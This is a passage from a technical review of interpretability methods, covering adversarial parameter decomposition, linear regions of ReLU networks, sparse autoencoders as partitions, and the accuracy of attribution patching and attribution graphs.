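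*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) developed SPD into *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which enforces four requirements with five loss terms.

The subcomponents must sum to the original weights. A remainder matrix makes up any difference, and one loss term keeps its entries small. The remainder always has importance 0, so the model must also work without it.

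The second loss term is meant to keep the number of subcomponents active at once small. A separate transformer takes the model's activations as input and assigns an importance g to every subcomponent at every token position, and the loss term penalises the sum of gᵖ. Over training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes the penalty more like a count of the active subcomponents.

Any set that includes the active subcomponents must be sufficient. The method multiplies each subcomponent by

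g + (1 − g)s

where s is between 0 and 1, and measures the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs. One loss term draws the values of s at random. Another chooses them by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.

Finally, each subcomponent must be simple. Two unrelated mechanisms that share a reading or writing direction add up to a single rank-one matrix, so having rank one doesn't ensure simplicity. The last loss term therefore penalises frequent use slightly more than proportionally. A subcomponent with importance 1 at n positions adds n log₂(1+n) to this term, so one used at 1,000 positions adds about 9,970, while two used at 500 each add about 8,970 in total.

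The third demand covers every combination because intermediate combinations can expose pieces that we invented to fit particular inputs. If a layer copies a plane, its matrix is the identity, which we could split into rrᵀ, ggᵀ, bbᵀ and a remainder of −1/2 times the identity. Suppose we call only rrᵀ important on red. That piece alone returns red correctly, and so do all four pieces together, but keeping just rrᵀ and ggᵀ gives (1.25, −0.43) instead of (1, 0).

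Testing random combinations can still miss large errors. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have importance 0, and half of them raise a score by 0.01 each while the other half lower it by 0.01 each. Random strengths typically shift the score by about 0.09, but an adversary that keeps only those that raise it shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without the adversarial loss term, some combinations made the reconstruction worse than random.

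The same example shows that the adversarial test can be too strict. When a network computes in superposition, its idle circuits add small errors that usually cancel. An adversary can make these errors add up on one input, even though the network isn't using the circuits in any ordinary sense. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of strengths for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

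### Results on a small language model

VPD split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use after training, and on average 205 were active at each token position. The table compares the model's loss with different subcomponents kept. Its last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

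| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The active subcomponents thus reproduce a much less trained model. Adversarial removal does more damage, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing all 50,277 tokens with equal probability would give at most 10.8, so the decomposition fails the strictest version of its own test.

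Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a model's neuron layers. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts or parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the objectives matched, VPD's advantage disappeared. VPD was less sensitive than transcoders to differences between training and evaluation, so the comparison is better evidence of VPD's robustness than of its sparsity.

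The evidence on feature splitting is stronger. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This difference would be expected from requiring any combination to work, because an invented narrow piece would distort the output whenever it was left in. However, a stable count doesn't show that each run found the same pieces.

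### Attention, circuits and a hand edit

A rank-one subcomponent of a query or key matrix can span all the heads in a layer. Each head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, so researchers can follow one computation across heads. In the model's second attention layer, one such pair was active on almost every token and favoured nearby tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. These removal results are much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the spread of the weights across heads, because the method lets every subcomponent span the heads.

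Another query subcomponent responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and paired with a key subcomponent for "it". The pair detected phrases such as "it is", but sometimes linked a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query subcomponent also gave high readings after "he" or "she", where its importance was usually zero. A high reading therefore doesn't show that the model needs the subcomponent.

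The adversarial test also changed how large a circuit appeared to be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents without the adversary, they found six that raised this to 0.895. Adversarial choices for the other subcomponents reduced it to less than 0.0005. The six could produce the answer, but they didn't suppress the pathways that favoured other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. This larger circuit may include unnecessary subcomponents, since an adversary working on a single prompt can exploit that prompt's noise.

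To test whether they could edit a mechanism by hand, they chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons. They changed its writing direction to the one that raises the score of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained *LoRA* adapters, which are small low-rank changes to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. They chose this task because a few subcomponents handled it and almost nothing else, so the result shows that they understood this piece, but not that most behaviours would be as easy to edit.

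### Are these the network's own mechanisms?

The method needs a lot of compute, which is an obstacle to using it on larger models. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, the transformer that assigns importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. They suggest that better adversaries and importance functions would help, and that decomposing a model only on a chosen kind of text might take less compute. The GPT-2 experiment shows the risk of restricting the text, because less text leaves more unused weights in which training can build new circuits.

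The result also depends on how simplicity is measured. Bushnaq and colleagues use rank and frequency of use as substitutes for computational simplicity, and acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of it. To identify mechanisms that span several matrices, they group subcomponents that tend to be active together. They did not carefully tune the setting that balances the number of groups against their size, but their main results rely little on it because they found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping.

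A more basic objection, which Shi and colleagues attribute to Olah and colleagues (2025), is that a trained network may not consist of separate mechanisms that add up in its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their method assumes less than transcoders do, because any combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas a transcoder can compute functions that the original layer cannot. They also say that calling the pieces "ground truth" requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Their reply answers the concern about architecture but leaves open whether mechanisms add linearly.

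The colour example has a unique answer once we fix the reading directions and require exact outputs. We can do neither for a trained network. VPD has to learn the reading directions, tolerates some error, and balances its demands using coefficients that the researchers choose. Kruskal's condition can't guarantee a unique decomposition, because no matrix satisfies it, so only the network's behaviour can rule out alternatives. Nobody has proved that approximately satisfying the four demands determines the pieces. Even if training runs agreed closely, that would show only that this procedure reliably finds one decomposition, since a different one might satisfy the demands equally well.

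## What do the linear regions of a ReLU network explain?

In a ReLU network, the set of active neurons largely determines which pieces of a parameter decomposition matter on a given input. While that set stays the same, the network computes a single affine function, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. The inputs that activate the same neurons form a region with flat sides. Some researchers have proposed groups of these regions, rather than directions, as the basic unit for describing a network.

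### One affine map per region

Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. For a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Multiplying by D sets the inactive neurons' rows of W₁ and entries of b₁ to zero. D changes only when a neuron switches on or off, so f is affine on each region of inputs where the same neurons are active. In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own D, and the matrix of the affine map is a product such as W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

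For example, suppose three neurons have no biases, read the colour directions r, g and b at 120 degrees to each other, and each write their own direction back. The plane divides into six wedges of 60 degrees. In the wedge around red, only the red neuron is active and the matrix is rrᵀ. In the next wedge towards green, the green neuron is also active and the matrix is rrᵀ + ggᵀ. Crossing a boundary normally switches one neuron on or off, so the matrices of neighbouring regions differ by a matrix of rank at most one.

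Each first-layer neuron cuts the input space along a flat boundary, so the first layer's regions are convex polytopes, some of them unbounded. Within each region, the input to a second-layer neuron is an affine function of the network's input. That neuron's boundary is therefore also flat within the region, although it can bend where it enters the next one. The same argument applies to each later layer, so every region is convex. These polytopes are sets of inputs, unlike the polygons and polytopes that feature directions form in toy models.

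Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions from linear regions. An *activation region* is a set of inputs that activate the same neurons, while a *linear region* is a connected set on which the network's output is affine. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two activation regions but only one linear region, because it equals x everywhere. Linear regions can also be non-convex. The function ReLU(1 − |x| − |y|) is zero outside a diamond, so one linear region surrounds the diamond. For typical weights, most neighbouring activation regions have different affine maps, and the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close.

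### How many regions there are

With two inputs, each neuron in a one-layer network draws a line across the plane. Suppose that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. The n-th line crosses the n−1 earlier ones, which divide it into n segments, and each segment cuts one region in two. Adding up these contributions gives

1 + n + n(n−1)/2

regions, or seven for three lines. The colour neurons produce only six because their lines all pass through the origin. Giving each neuron a bias of −0.1 moves the lines apart and creates a seventh region, a small triangle around the origin in which every neuron is off.

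For n neurons and d inputs, the general formula is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from n. If n is at most d, the sum is 2ⁿ, so every pattern of active neurons occurs. A ReLU layer with the dimensions of those in GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons reading 768 numbers, has about 10⁷⁴⁹ regions.

Adding layers can increase the number of linear regions much faster than adding neurons to a single layer. The two-neuron function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the interval from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in two, so the next layer's function is repeated in both halves. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and divide the interval into 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21.

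In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues use foldings of this kind in many dimensions to prove that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A network with N neurons can have at most 2ᴺ regions, because each region needs its own activation pattern.

Networks with random weights have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, if N is at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit volume of input space is at most

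(TN)ᵈ/d!

The constant T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases, but not directly on depth. A neuron adds many boundaries along a line only if its input crosses its threshold many times. With moderate gradients and random biases, the input typically crosses only a few times per unit of length. In the folding network, inputs cross thresholds so often because the weights are coordinated, and the network's slope reaches 1,024 after ten layers.

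Their experiments suggest that training doesn't change the number of regions much. Before training, a network with three layers of 32 neurons should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in a plane. When they trained such networks to memorise random labels for points in a plane, the number rose, but only by a small constant factor. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to the weights do not destroy regions, so networks with exponentially many regions are not isolated exceptions. However, training seems very unlikely to produce them.

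These counts are small only compared with the theoretical maximum. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines and planes through the input space. When the input dimension d exceeds the number of neurons N, their bound per unit volume becomes 2ᴺ. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, for example, and their small network has 96 neurons. So the theorem doesn't make it practical to list a real network's regions.

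### Networks as splines

Mathematicians call a function built from affine pieces an *affine spline*. Fitting one usually means choosing where the pieces meet and then choosing a function for each. A *max-affine spline* avoids the first step by taking the largest of several affine functions:

z(x) = the maximum over r of (⟨aᵣ, x⟩ + βᵣ)

The slopes aᵣ and offsets βᵣ then determine the boundaries. The absolute value is the maximum of x and −x, and a ReLU neuron is the maximum of 0 and ⟨w, x⟩ + b.

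*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) describes a layer as a set of max-affine splines, one per output, and a network as a composition of such layers. The same description covers layers that use the absolute value or *max-pooling*, which keeps the largest of several activations. A maximum of affine functions is convex, but a composition of layers need not be, because later weights can be negative. The formulation connects networks to older results in approximation theory and clustering, but it does not specify which regions training produces.

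### The polytope proposal

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues that linear regions solve a problem with feature directions. If a direction has a fixed meaning, making an activation vector longer should change only the strength of what it represents. But when Black, Sharkey and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the image classifier InceptionV1 labelled it a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify that range.

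A plain ReLU network needs biases for this effect. Without them, multiplying an activation vector by a positive number multiplies every later value by the same number, so no neuron switches on or off and the top class stays the same. With a bias of −1, a neuron that reads a feature is off when the feature's strength is 0.5 and on when it is 2.

Black and colleagues label each region with a *spline code*, a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The *Hamming distance* between two codes is the number of entries in which they differ. Regions with similar codes should usually have similar affine maps, unless the neurons that differ have unusually large weights. Black and colleagues propose treating a group of nearby regions with similar maps as a unit, which they suggest calling a feature. Directions keep their meaning within such a group but may change meaning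 outside it.

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested three predictions. The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with a single meaning. Most clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 did have one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or a string of DNA. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because nearby activations tend to have similar meanings anyway. Clustering the spline codes alone also produced meaningful groups, such as decimal points or phrases about spans of time. But a code confines the activation to a small part of the space, so it retains much of the information in the original vector.

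They factorised the activations of a GPT-2 layer into 64 non-negative directions and compared these with the clusters of codes. The directions appeared to be largely monosemantic, which went against the strong form of their view, since some directions can therefore keep their meaning across many regions.

The second prediction was that more boundaries separate inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between two images by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the distance between their activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but it grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. This supports a link between boundaries and meaning, but it does not show that regions are the right units,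 since any classifier has to separate its classes somewhere.

The third prediction, that scaling an activation changes the predicted class where boundaries are dense, largely failed. Density peaked about halfway between the activation and the origin, even for random directions. As the activation was scaled up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the class still changed. Black and colleagues conclude that boundaries may mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

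The upper limit need not involve a region boundary. Within one region, the network applies a single affine map, so each class score is an affine function of the scale t, but the class with the highest score can still change. If one score is 3 + t and another is 2t, the second overtakes the first at t = 3 without any neuron switching on or off.

### Regions during training

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) uses the density of regions to study how networks learn. It estimates the density around an input x by choosing random perpendicular directions, moving a short distance r both ways along each, and counting the neurons that are on at some of these points and off at others. This count, the *local complexity*, measures how many boundaries pass close to x without listing any regions.

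Across many image classifiers, the average local complexity around data points fell, rose and then fell again during training. During the final fall, the boundaries between linear regions moved away from the training examples and gathered near the *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes. Humayun and colleagues call this *region migration*. It coincided with a delayed gain in robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. For one classifier trained on small colour photographs, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and almost matched its accuracy on ordinary test images after 200,000.

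They conclude that region migration causes both this robustness and grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier. The timing fits, but robustness also depends on the slopes inside the regions, not just on having few boundaries nearby. The function 1,000x, for example, has no boundaries, yet a small change to x changes its output a lot.

Later work supports the pattern more clearly than the causal claim. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports that local complexity keeps falling after the training error reaches zero, as does the *Linear Mapping Number*, a related measure that equals the number of linear regions in simple cases. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) finds that stronger weight decay typically lowers local complexity, and derives a bound for late training that also falls as weight decay increases. Its argument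 about grokking is heuristic because it relies on a result that assumes smooth networks. Weight decay can also reduce slopes, so it could improve robustness independently of its effect on complexity.

### Sparse autoencoders as partitions

Sparse autoencoders are piecewise affine too. While the set of active latents S stays the same, an SAE with ReLU or TopK latents computes

ĥ = W_dec P_S(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

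where P_S sets all latents outside S to zero. The rank of this map is at most the number of active latents. In a ReLU SAE the pieces join continuously, but a TopK SAE's output can jump when one latent replaces another.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, identify the shapes of the TopK regions. Let μᵢ be latent i's encoder direction and bᵢ its bias, and set αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖μᵢ‖². Then

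‖h − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖h‖² − 2(⟨μᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ)

Because ‖h‖² is the same for every latent, the k latents with the largest encoder readings are the k with the smallest adjusted distance on the left. A *power diagram* divides a space according to which centre has the smallest adjusted distance, and a TopK SAE gives the version based on the k centres with the smallest adjusted distances. An SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 32 has about 10⁸⁰ possible active sets.

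Not every power diagram can arise this way, because the regions all draw on the same set of latents. Each region's centre is the average of its k latents' encoder directions. With four latents and k = 2, the six centres are the midpoints between pairs of four points, so they can't be the corners of a regular hexagon. This makes precise the earlier argument of Hindupur and colleagues that an encoder limits which concepts its latents can isolate.

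An SAE gives up some accuracy by using the same decoder directions in every region of the partition. The simplest method to compare it with, *k-means clustering*, replaces every point in a region with the region's average. The most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder also adds a separate principal component analysis in each region. On 100 points in three clusters, Budd and colleagues' TopK SAEs had lower errors than k-means but higher errors than k-means with a local principal component. The local method is more accurate because it can choose new directions in every region, but its first coefficient in one region is then unrelated to its first coefficient in another. An SAE's shared directions allow a latent to have one meaning across many regions.

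Budd and colleagues also used this view to design a training method, a form of alternating minimisation. It finds the best decoder for the current regions exactly, by least squares, and then updates the encoder, which sets the regions, by gradient descent. On handwritten digits, it had a lower test error than ordinary training, especially with little data. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, it did better than ordinary training for SAEs with ReLU latents and made the codes about 15 per cent sparser. For SAEs with TopK latents, it was unstable at small k and did worse than ordinary training even at k = 320 and 640. Their convergence theorem does not cover the practical algorithm, which solves the encoder step only approximately.

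### Grouping regions and handling smooth networks

Even training on 10 trillion tokens produces only about 10¹³ activation vectors per layer, so almost all of a large layer's regions never contain one. Any useful description has to group regions, and the geometry alone doesn't determine how. For example, Hamming distance between activation patterns gives every neuron equal weight, although some neurons affect the output much more than others.

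Another disadvantage of clustering, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, is that it assigns each activation to a single group, while a sum of feature directions can describe several properties at once. Twenty on-or-off features require 20 directions, but their combinations could occupy about a million regions. They suggest looking for a sparse set of features in the spline codes instead of clustering them, but say they are not sure whether the benefits of using regions outweigh the drawbacks.

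Another option is to group activations by their effects. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found areas in which small changes to an activation barely affect a transformer's output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. Similar prompts tended to fall in the same area, and the areas became more distinct with training and model size. They appeared to be much larger than polytopes. These groups are clearly connected to behaviour, but finding them requires the model's outputs as well as its pattern of active neurons.

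Most large language models are also not piecewise affine. For smooth activation functions, Balestriero and Baraniuk replace each hard region with a probability. Swish, for example, can be written as

Swish(t) = p × t + (1 − p) × 0, where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Swish is an average of the two pieces of a ReLU, weighted by the probability p that the unit is on. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, has the same form with a different p. Because p changes with the input, the average no longer gives the local slope. At t = 2, p is 0.88 while the slope of Swish is 1.09. Soft regions reproduce the function's value exactly but lack the single affine map that makes hard regions easy to analyse. Some measurements can still be used with smooth activations. Humayun and colleagues observed region migration in a transformer with GELU neurons by counting sign changes in the neurons' inputs.

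Products of activations are a more serious difficulty. A ReGLU layer multiplies a ReLU by another linear function, so it is quadratic on each region rather than affine, and analysing it requires the tensor methods described earlier. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on other tokens, and Black and colleagues leave open how to define regions for it. Normalisation isn't affine either, and in transformers it also weakens the argument from scaling because it largely removes differences in the length of the residual stream vector.

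Linear regions have uses that feature directions lack. Because the affine maps are exact, *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) can point to methods that find every output a ReLU network can reach, which matters for proving that a network is safe. Regions also explain why a direction's effect can depend on its strength and on which other features are active. Studying regions during training revealed changes that accuracy on ordinary test data did not. But none of these studies uses regions to trace how a language model performs a task, as researchers have done with attention heads and parameter subcomponents.

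## When is a first-order approximation good enough for attribution?

Within one linear region, a ReLU network's gradient predicts the effect of any change exactly. But the changes that interest researchers usually cross many boundaries, and most language models aren't piecewise affine. *Attribution* methods still use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to an output, because one gradient calculation covers every component at once. The estimates often identify the most important components, but the estimated sizes of their effects can be far off.

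### The gradient and the remainder

Let M(a) be a number computed from the model's output, such as one token's score minus another's, as a function of an activation vector a. The gradient ∇M lists the derivatives of M with respect to the entries of a. For several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix called the *Jacobian*, with one row per output. If a changes to a + δ, Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ⟨∇M, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

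where H, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives at a. First-order attribution keeps only ⟨∇M, δ⟩. For a small enough change, the quadratic term dominates the error, so halving the change divides the error by about four. But attribution usually concerns a change of fixed size, such as the difference between a model's activations for two names, and that may not be small.

Suppose M(x) = ReLU(x − 1) and x moves from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the predicted effect is 0, but the true effect is 1. The second derivative at 0 is also 0, so adding the quadratic term doesn't help.

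*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the path from the starting point, or *baseline*, to the end point. Here the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1. With several inputs, each input's attribution is its change times its average partial derivative. The attributions add up to the total change in M by the fundamental theorem of calculus, a property called *completeness*.

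Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is split among the inputs. If M = xy and both inputs move from 0 to 1 along a straight line, each gets an attribution of 1/2. If x moves first and y second, x gets 0 and y gets 1. Attributions also depend on the baseline. For ReLU(x − 1), the input x = 2 gets an attribution of 1 relative to a baseline of 0, but −1 relative to a baseline of 3.

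### Activation patching and its linear approximation

*Activation patching* measures a component's effect directly. Researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, replace the component's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second, and recompute the later layers. The effect is the resulting change in M. Testing all 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small this way takes about 37,000 forward passes for one pair of prompts.

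*Attribution patching* replaces each measurement with ⟨∇M, δ⟩, where δ is the difference between the component's two activations. Two forward passes give all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The same method can score *edges*, the connections between pairs of components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this takes a small constant number of passes, instead of a number of forward passes proportional to the number of edges.

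Early tests showed that the approximation lost accuracy. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated and measured effects of edges had an R² of only 0.27. The line of best fit suggested that the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects, although noise in the estimates would also flatten the line.

Activation patching is itself limited because it measures the effect of one component at a time, relative to one contrasting prompt. Suppose M is the larger of two components' values, and both values are 1. Replacing either value with 0 leaves M unchanged, but replacing both lowers M to 0. Accurate estimates of single effects therefore don't guarantee a correct account of how components work together.

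### Where gradients mislead

A first-order approximation can fail when attention is saturated. If a head chooses between two tokens and the first token's score exceeds the second's by s, the first token's attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). At s = 10, the weight is almost exactly 1 and its slope with respect to s is about 0.00005. If a patch changes s to −10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.0009, but it falls by almost 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small attention weight α becomes large only when its score rises by about ln(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001.

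**Cancelling effects.** Suppose a component adds its value a to the output directly and subtracts min(a, 1) through a later neuron that saturates. At a = 0.5 the two slopes cancel and the gradient is 0. Raising a to 2 still increases the output by 1, because the second path stops growing. (The combined function is ReLU(a − 1) again.)

A first-order approximation can be inaccurate when a layer normalises its input. For example, if the layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, the first output entry is 0.6. Replacing the 3 with 0 lowers this output by 0.6, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.38 because the approximation holds the effect of the changing length constant.

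Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem. AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) recalculates the softmax when a query or key changes instead of approximating it linearly. It also reduces cancellation by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. *Relevance patching* (RelP) replaces the gradient with a signal whose total stays the same from layer to layer. RelP still needs only one backward pass, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains.

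The most common way to improve the first-order approximation for edges is EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages gradients at several points between the two prompts' input embeddings. This helps when the gradient is nearly zero at the starting point. But all components change together along this path, whereas activation patching changes one at a time. For example, suppose the output metric is M = xy, where x and y are the activations of two components, and both move from 0 to 1. EAP-IG gives x an effect of 1/2, but patching x alone has no effect because y is still 0.

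Using the gradient at the midpoint of the change takes less compute. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that this comes close to the true effect of swapping a whole activation vector at the position where the model gives its answer. In the normalisation example, the midpoint gradient predicts a fall of 0.62, close to the true 0.60. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives 0.57, an error about twice as large in the opposite direction. In the attention example, however, the midpoint gradient predicts that a weight will fall by 5, although it can fall by at most 1.

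### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the quadratic term, ½ δᵀHδ. They differentiate ⟨∇M, δ⟩ once more to compute this term without building H. The relevant curvature is that of the whole network after the patched component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on local curvature alone made the estimates much worse.

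For large changes, splitting δ into K equal steps and correcting each one reduces the remaining error bound in proportion to 1/K². The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The prompts differed by a swapped name in the IOI task and by a random token in the factual task.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
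|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A single correction can overshoot badly, as it did for Pythia. The large errors on factual prompts are harder to explain, because integrated gradients along a component's own path must converge to the true effect given enough steps. An error of 40 per cent after ten steps suggests that the gradient changes abruptly along the path, or that the gradient and the patch don't correspond to quite the same intervention.

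GIM, a repair aimed at softmax and normalisation, had larger errors than the plain gradient on 12 of 13 tasks. Its designers intended it for scoring edges in circuits, so a poor result on single components doesn't show that it scores edges badly. Zhang and Wang left AtP* and RelP out of the comparison because those methods score units of a different size.

Plain gradients did much better at finding important components than at measuring their effects. On GPT-2's IOI task, they found 95 per cent of the 20 most important heads, and the correction found all 20. But the estimate for an individual head can be badly wrong. One head that detects repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

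To find such mistakes, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, they flagged the 40 per cent of components with a ratio above 0.3. This caught 89 per cent of the components with errors above half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio is also of little use for ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0, where both terms are zero.

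The correction needs at least one extra backward pass for each component, while patching that component exactly takes one forward pass. For a short list of suspect components, exact patching is simpler and leaves no approximation error.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. Two of the three also wrote the previous paper, so this is not an independent check.

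With 256 measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same time only on the largest estimates. It works because many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain was in accuracy rather than ranking.

Measuring the neurons with the largest estimated effects reduced the total error to 1 per cent of the total effect, but the number of neurons required varied greatly between tasks. It was 32 of a layer's 14,336 neurons for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual prompts. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less dependable. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts but raised it by 52 per cent on IOI in one model.

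### Making the interactions linear

Instead of correcting an approximation, researchers can build a model in which the interactions they want to measure are exactly linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this for one prompt at a time:

1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's neuron layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones.
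2. They replace the neuron layers with these features.
3. They freeze every attention weight and every normalisation factor at its value on the chosen prompt.
4. They add fixed error vectors to make up for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

When its attention weights are frozen, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds them up. Each feature's input, before the activation threshold, is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error vectors. Suppose an earlier feature has the value 2, and a head moves its output with an attention weight of 0.5. After multiplication by W_OV, the earlier feature's decoder direction has an inner product of 0.6 with the later feature's encoder direction. The contribution along this path is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as edges between features, leading from the prompt's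 tokens to the model's output.

The contributions add up exactly to the output the model produced, but they don't predict what a change to the original model would do. Swish, for example, equals p × t, where p depends on t, so freezing p keeps Swish's value correct but gives the wrong slope. The original model's gradient does predict the effect of a small change.

### What the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information attention heads moved, but not why the heads attended where they did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but omits the induction step that made the model attend there. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified that option. Ameisen and colleagues call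 the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

The effect of freezing attention weights depends on the intervention. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, swapping a whole activation vector kept 90 per cent of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, but interventions along learned directions had side effects that ran largely through attention. One could also attribute attention scores to pairs of query and key features, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

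The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's absence can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for familiar names suppress. A graph has to include these suppressed features to explain why the model answers.

The error vectors are a further gap, because they feed into later features but are unexplained. The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for a smaller 18-layer model's transcoder with 10 million features. Without error vectors or freezing, the smaller model's replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded those where the original was very confident.

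In one example graph, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes, weighted by influence. But only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error vectors. Errors were a bigger problem in the graph for a malware request written in scrambled text. They made up almost all the nodes on the scrambled words, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

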